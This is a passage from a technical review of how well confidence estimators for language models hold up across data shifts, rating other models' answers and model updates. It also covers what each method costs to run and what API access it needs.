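| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

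For two of the four models, a temperature from the wrong domain was worse than using none. Retraining doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In the paper's open-ended test of calibration-aware fine-tuning, models trained on one set of factual questions, PopQA, were tested on another, TriviaQA. Even with the best weights, average ECE was higher than for the original models (0.111 against 0.085).

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared a fitted map, a probe and self-consistency under the same changes of data. Their map needs no graded examples. For each calibration question, the model writes two answers, and a program records whether they agree. A single such record says little about one question. But if $U$ is the score of the first answer, $B$ is 1 when the second answer agrees with it, and $S$ is the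 probability of agreement, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

Isotonic regression on many pairs can therefore learn the average self-consistency at each score. Once fitted, the map needs only one response per question. Zollo and colleagues applied it to token probabilities and to the output of a probe that predicts agreement from hidden states. The average ECEs with respect to correctness were:

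| Estimator | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Factual questions, same dataset | Factual questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities with map | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Probe with map | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

On mathematics, the map more than halved ECE on the dataset it was fitted on but raised ECE above its uncorrected level on the other. The probe degraded less. Self-consistency has no fitted parameters to become outdated, so its ECE hardly changed. It was still poorly calibrated on factual questions, because models often repeat the same wrong answer.

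### Rating another model's answers

An estimator doesn't have to share weights with the model it rates, as the tuned Mistral 7B's success with Llama 2 7B's answers showed. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this with larger models, training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were right. Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers more accurately, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers. When the predictors saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success.

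Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, but the question-only test is weak support for this. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have worked just as well.

The practical result is stronger. A generalized correctness model is a single rater trained on the graded answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3 8B on MMLU answers from eight models, then tested it on two models that it had never seen:

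| Rated model | Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Its own P(True) | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| | Rater trained on its answers | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| | Generalized correctness model | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | Its own P(True) | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| | Rater trained on its answers | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| | Generalized correctness model | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The general rater matched or beat raters trained on the model being evaluated, but it was also trained on eight times as many graded answers as each of them.

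Knowing which questions are hard may be enough for a rater to be calibrated for a model it has never seen. Suppose half of the questions are easy and a model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 50% of the hard ones right. A rater that assigns 0.9 to every easy question and 0.5 to every hard one has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.74, without access to the model or its answers. If the same questions are hard for other models of similar ability, the rater works for them too.

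These raters use more than question difficulty. Showing the general rater the chosen answer letter along with the question raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points, and showing it the full wording of the response raised accuracy further. The name of the model that wrote the answer mattered much less. Removing it lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 when the only other inputs were the question and the answer letter. Most of what the rater learned therefore applies to many models.

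The rater transferred less well to new questions than to new models. When trained on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a rater trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Fitting a recalibration map on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031. When the ranking transfers better than the confidence values, as it did here and in Kapoor and colleagues' programming test, a small set of new labels is enough to recalibrate the estimator.

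### Why ordinary tests hide the effect of an update

A rater that relies on question difficulty becomes underconfident when the model improves. If an update raises accuracy on the hard questions in the example from 50% to 90%, the rater will still give them a confidence of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues (September 2026) call an estimator persistently calibrated if its confidence keeps matching the model's knowledge as that knowledge changes, without new labels. For Olmo 3, they trained adapters on the checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 30% of the model's original training and tested them at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin 8B, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three. For comparison, they also trained adapters on the later checkpoints themselves, which shows what is achievable with fresh graded answers. Those answers are unavailable for a future model version.

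Testing on all the questions can make an outdated estimator look good, because a model update leaves most results unchanged. The correctness of Olmo 3 7B's answers changed on only 753 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions from 40% of the way through training to the end. Wang and colleagues showed the effect by reusing an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for later checkpoints. These scores had an AUROC of at least 0.80 for every model and dataset, even though they were computed without the later model or its answers.

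A knowledge contrast set removes this advantage. For a pair of checkpoints, it contains only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose an early checkpoint answers "Canberra" where a later one correctly answers "Melbourne". The estimator has to give the later checkpoint's answer a higher confidence, and knowing that the question is hard doesn't help, because both checkpoints answer the same question. The reused confidences are identical for both checkpoints, so their AUROC on contrast sets is exactly 0.5.

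Choosing questions this way also changes what good calibration means. If two checkpoints each have an 80% chance of being right, 0.8 is the correct confidence for both. But within the contrast set exactly one of them is right, so each has a 50% chance. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the two confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ into the probability that the first checkpoint is the one that got the question right:

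$$\tilde{p}_1 = \frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}$$

For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14. The formula assumes that the two outcomes are independent. This is questionable for two versions of one model, but a conversion fitted to the data gave similar results.

### How much do estimators miss after an update?

On all of Marin 8B's Jeopardy questions, self-consistency nearly tied with the adapter trained on the later checkpoints (AUROC 0.886 against 0.890). On the contrast sets, it reached only 0.760 against the adapter's 0.825, and it trailed for every other model and dataset too:

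| Contrast-set AUROC | Always favour the later version | Self-consistency | Adapter from early versions | Generalized correctness model | Adapter from later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, Marin 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 32B | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.827 |
| Jeopardy, Olmo 3 7B | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
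| Jeopardy, Marin 8B | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.825 |
| Jeopardy, Olmo 3 32B | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.840 |

The first column gives the results of a rule that ignores the answers and assumes the newer version is right. It does well because models mostly improve during training. On Marin's Jeopardy questions, self-consistency scores 0.760, only 0.025 above this rule.

A measure that gives equal weight to knowledge gained and knowledge lost avoids this problem. By that measure, self-consistency gave Marin's right Jeopardy answer a higher confidence than the wrong one 67% of the time. The adapter from early versions did so 70% of the time. The adapter from later versions, which had fresh labels, did so 73% of the time, but still put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

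Recalibration can't close the gap. Wang and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to self-consistency scores on the early checkpoints. This nearly eliminated the scores' calibration error on the full datasets but did not improve their AUROC on the contrast sets.

Adapters trained on early model versions clearly beat self-consistency for Olmo 3 7B on Jeopardy, but clearly lost to it for Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA, where they did worse than always favouring the later version. Their confidence values could also become outdated. On all of Marin's Jeopardy questions, the adapter trained on early versions had a calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.027 for the one trained on later versions. This was a large update, since Marin's test checkpoints had seen more than twice as much text as its training checkpoints.

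The generalized correctness model, in the version Xiao and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, did best where it had at least as much knowledge as the model it rated. Its underlying model, Qwen3 8B, could answer many of the questions in Olmo 3 7B's contrast sets and could pick out the right answer without any access to Olmo. It could answer fewer of the questions for the stronger models, and for Marin the correctness model did no better than always favouring the later version. A fixed external rater is therefore likely to become less useful as the models it rates improve.

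### What training on several versions gains

The adapters in the table were trained on several checkpoints at once. Training on only one early checkpoint lowered the contrast-set AUROC for Marin from 0.806 to 0.642 on TriviaQA and from 0.759 to 0.562 on Jeopardy. Using several checkpoints helped the Olmo models much less, raising AUROC by at most 0.03 and not at all for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA.

Part of the gain could come from having more graded answers, so Wang and colleagues separated the effect of more answers from the effect of more varied weights, using adapters trained on Olmo 3 7B's later checkpoints. On Jeopardy, a separate adapter for each checkpoint reached 0.826, which rose to 0.833 when each adapter was given the answers from all the checkpoints. A single adapter trained on every checkpoint's weights but only one checkpoint's answers reached 0.841, and using all the weights and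 all the answers gave 0.855. Training on different weights helped more than adding answers, presumably because it discourages the adapter from relying on features that only one version has.

On TriviaQA, an adapter trained on a checkpoint 10% of the way through Olmo 3 7B's training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on that final checkpoint. The final checkpoint's adapter had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the early one. Features that exist early in training seem to persist, while an adapter trained late can depend on features that the early model lacks. These results come from one seed, but they suggest that an operator who returns to an older model version shouldn't keep the newer version's adapter.

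Wang and colleagues also trained adapters on two checkpoints, using random labels for the second. Performance generally collapsed on the second checkpoint but didn't suffer on the first. An adapter can therefore work well on the current version and be useless on the next, and testing it only on the current version wouldn't reveal the problem.

Sometimes it is better to keep the old model as the rater. For Marin on Jeopardy, an early checkpoint with its adapter rated the later checkpoints' answers with a contrast-set AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.759 when the adapter was moved to the later checkpoints and 0.825 when an adapter was trained on them. This isn't a general solution, since the old model was the better rater in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. It would also probably lack too much of the new model's knowledge if the new model were much stronger.

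All of this evidence concerns base models and short factual answers. Commercial updates usually also change post-training, which could affect stated confidence and token probabilities in ways these checkpoints don't show.

Self-consistency, which needs no training, held up better than the early adapters on several of the updated models but lost more when the subject changed. For Olmo 3 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.884 on TriviaQA to 0.738 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The adapter trained on TriviaQA answers from early checkpoints fell from 0.880 to 0.805. The adapter trained on answers from later checkpoints also scored 0.805 on BioASQ, so its newer labels gave it no advantage on the new subject.

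## What does each approach cost to run, and what access does it need?

Self-consistency needs no retraining after a model update, but the model must generate several extra answers to every question. An adapter needs graded examples and a training run first, but then adds only a short pass per question. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many questions the model answers before its next update. The estimates below exclude the cost of choosing and tuning the method. Trying 20 settings would multiply the training cost by 20.

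### The work per question

A language model reads the tokens of a prompt in parallel but needs a separate pass for each token it writes, so writing usually takes far more time per token. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, an answer has 50, and a request to judge the answer has another 50. Each method then adds roughly this much work:

| Method | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written |
|---|---|---|
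| Token probabilities of the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Probe on hidden states from the original pass | 0 | 0 |
| Stated confidence in the same response | 10 | 5 |
| P(True), appended to the response | 50 | 1 |
| Tuned adapter, separate pass | 200 | 1 |
| Ten more samples | 0 | 500 |
| Ten paraphrases | 1,100 | 1,500 |

These figures assume that the server caches its computation for text it has already processed. Without caching, the model has to process 200 input tokens for P(True) and 1,000 for the ten samples. An ordinary adapter requires reprocessing the question and answer with or without caching. Paraphrasing takes the most computation here because a model first has to generate ten new 100-token questions.

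Running a probe takes very little computation. One the size of SAPLMA has about 1.1 million weights, so it needs about 1/7,000 of the computation that an 8-billion-parameter model uses for one token. CCPS takes more because it reruns the output layer several times for every answer token. In Llama 3.1 8B, that layer has about 525 million weights, so CCPS's gradient calculation and five steps add roughly 40% to the computation needed to generate the answer.

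Sampling also requires a way to decide which answers agree. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed to group samples by meaning grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten samples make 45 pairs, whereas comparing each sample only with the answer being scored takes ten comparisons. The model can generate the samples in parallel, so the user doesn't wait ten times as long, but the GPU still does the extra work.

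The number of prompts alone can be a poor guide to running time. In Li and colleagues' tests on a single A40 GPU, ConfTuner's models took 1 minute, while an ensemble that prompted the original model three times took 10, presumably because each prompt asked for several guesses with confidences. That format also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 87% to 37%, so an operator would need a separate request to get a good answer.

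### The cost of grading and training

Automatic grading is cheap. At 300 tokens per answer, grading 20,000 answers takes 6 million tokens, which cost $6 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Expert grading can cost more than training. If a specialist earns $50 an hour and takes two minutes per answer, 1,000 grades cost about $1,670, compared with $96 for two GPU-days at $2 per GPU-hour. Training-free estimators also incur some of this grading cost, because they need graded answers for a recalibration map and a test.

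Some methods use more compute to create training data than to train on it. SaySelf samples 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions, or 9 million in total. Even if each response took only a tenth of a GPU-second, sampling would take about 10 GPU-days, while Li and colleagues report that training took two hours on four GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 responses.

The hidden states that a probe trains on take up little space. For the 20,000 training questions in *Grounded or Guessing?*, storing two states per question, one with the image and one without, takes about 330 MB at 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number.

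Reinforcement learning takes more compute than supervised tuning. For a developer who already uses reinforcement learning, RLCR adds little compute, since it only changes the reward and makes the responses somewhat longer.

### When does training pay for itself?

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of training, $c_{\text{sample}}$ the cost of sampling per question and $c_{\text{tuned}}$ the cost of a tuned rating. Training becomes cheaper than sampling after

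$$N^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{sample}} - c_{\text{tuned}}}$$

questions. Suppose training takes two GPU-days, or 172,800 GPU-seconds. Ten extra samples take one GPU-second each, and a tuned rating takes 0.1 GPU-seconds. The saving is 9.9 GPU-seconds per question, so training breaks even after about 17,500 questions.

That figure is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | One-off cost, GPU-seconds | Saving per question, GPU-seconds | Break-even, questions |
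|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 172,800 | 9.9 | 17,500 |
| Three samples instead of ten | 172,800 | 2.9 | 59,600 |
| Twelve GPU-days of training | 1,036,800 | 9.9 | 104,700 |
| ConfTuner's training time | 960 | 9.9 | 97 |
| Base case plus 1,000 expert grades | 3,172,800 | 9.9 | 320,500 |
| Responses of 5,000 tokens | 4,320,000 | 997.5 | 4,300 |

Kapoor and colleagues report "1-3 GPU days with 4 NVIDIA RTX8000 (48GB) GPUs" per run. This is ambiguous, but if it means up to three days on all four GPUs, each run takes up to twelve GPU-days. ConfTuner trained for only four minutes on four GPUs. The main reason for the difference is probably the amount of training. Kapoor and colleagues' runs processed 320,000 examples, counting repeats, while ConfTuner processed 4,000 in two passes through its 2,000 examples.

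The row for expert grades converts their cost into GPU time at $2 per GPU-hour. The result shows that a break-even calculation based only on compute can be badly wrong when labels are expensive.

Long reasoning traces favour training. If a response has 5,000 tokens instead of 50, ten samples take 1,000 GPU-seconds instead of 10. The table assumes that rating and training each take 25 times as long, because the adapter must process the whole trace. Training takes much more GPU time, but the saving per question grows even faster, so the break-even point falls to about 4,300 questions.

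Whenever a model update requires retraining the estimator, the count of questions needed to break even starts over. OpenAI will shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 491 days after its version date. An estimator trained once for a model with that lifespan would break even at 36 questions a day in the base case. If the model changed every month, the estimator would need about 580 questions a day. Grading can cost less after an update because answers that haven't changed can keep their old grades.

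None of these calculations show training saving compute over a fast training-free method such as P(True), which takes about as long to run as a tuned model's rating. Training therefore has to give better estimates to be worthwhile. On Llama 3.1 8B, ConfTuner's average AUROC over five datasets was 0.674, barely higher than P(True)'s 0.669. Its ECE was much lower (0.108 against 0.343), but applying a recalibration map to P(True) might close much of that gap.

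Better confidence estimates can also reduce spending on a larger model. Li and colleagues had Llama answer first, then sent its 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. With the same number of GPT-4o calls, accuracy was up to 9.3% higher on HotpotQA and 5.5% higher on TruthfulQA when they selected answers by ConfTuner's confidence rather than the untuned model's.

### What access does each method need?

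Each level of access in this table normally includes the ones above it:

| Access | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, self-consistency, paraphrases, P(True) by counting sampled replies |
| Token probabilities | Sequence probability, P(True) in a single pass, temperature scaling over answer options, DACA |
| Hidden states | P(IK), SAPLMA, BICR, BaseCal's projection, CCPS (which also needs the output layer) |
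| Trainable weights | LoRA adapters, ConfTuner, calibration-aware fine-tuning, RLCR, VL-Calibration |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression work at every level. Open-weight models offer all four levels.

Users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models get little more than text. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities or adjust the sampling temperature only with reasoning switched off. They can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't tune the temperature for self-consistency on those two.

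The other three models may have a way around this. GPT-6.1 Terra could write an answer with reasoning and then judge it in a second request with reasoning off, which would provide the token probabilities that P(True) needs. It's unclear how well this quick judgment would work for answers that took a lot of reasoning to find. Output formats can also cause problems. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that these older models returned no token probabilities when the output had to follow a fixed structure.

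Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface never returns token probabilities and gives only one answer per request, so ten samples require ten requests. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1 and treats higher values as 1.

Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar limit. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Podivin reports getting an error when he requested token probabilities through the model's OpenAI-compatible interface. This is little evidence of whether Gemini 4 or Google's own interface provides them.

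Fine-tuning is also hard to get for these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working when their base models shut down on January 14. Anthropic doesn't currently offer fine-tuning through the Claude API, though customers can ask about it. AWS lists Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, among those its customers can fine-tune.

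Hosted fine-tuning services may not support every method. They typically accept example texts and apply ordinary language-model training, which is enough to teach a model target percentages, as Probe-SD does, but ConfTuner needs a custom loss computed from the model's logits.

### Rating a closed model with an open one

A user who can't train a closed model can train an open one to rate the closed model's answers. This is ordinary calibration-tuning, except that the graded answers come from the closed model. The open model then rates each new answer from its text alone. Kapoor and colleagues suggested this use after finding that ratings transfer between models.

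Li and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.1 8B with ConfTuner to rate GPT-4o's answers. The averages over five datasets were:

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's stated confidence | 0.164 | 0.595 |
| Average confidence from three GPT-4o prompts | 0.150 | 0.641 |
| Tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 0.628 |

The much smaller model's confidence ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Nearly all the improvement in ECE came from HotpotQA (0.261 to 0.111) and TruthfulQA (0.313 to 0.156). The gain in AUROC is less impressive because three quarters of it came from StrategyQA. On GSM8K's math problems, the rater's AUROC was only 0.541, compared with 0.628 for the three prompts.

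Llama's lead in ECE also comes partly from its training labels. A recalibration map fitted to the same labels could narrow the gap for the three-prompt average, which already ranked answers slightly better than Llama did. Llama's main advantage would then be its lower cost.

The results may be worse for newer closed models, whose mistakes are harder for an 8-billion-parameter model to recognize. The rater also can't check hidden reasoning. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface leaves out Claude's reasoning, and its native interface can return only a summary.

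The tuned rater's cost advantage over sampling depends on keeping its GPU busy. If a closed model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, ten more 50-token answers to a 100-token question cost 3.5 cents. A tuned rating uses less than a hundredth of a cent of GPU time, but a GPU rented around the clock at $2 an hour costs $48 a day. A rater with its own GPU is therefore cheaper than sampling only above about 1,370 questions a day, before counting the cost of training. If every answer takes 5,000 tokens of billed reasoning, ten samples cost about $2.50 and the threshold falls to about 19 questions a day. An operator with fewer questions could save them up and rent the GPU for a few minutes, if nobody needs the ratings immediately.
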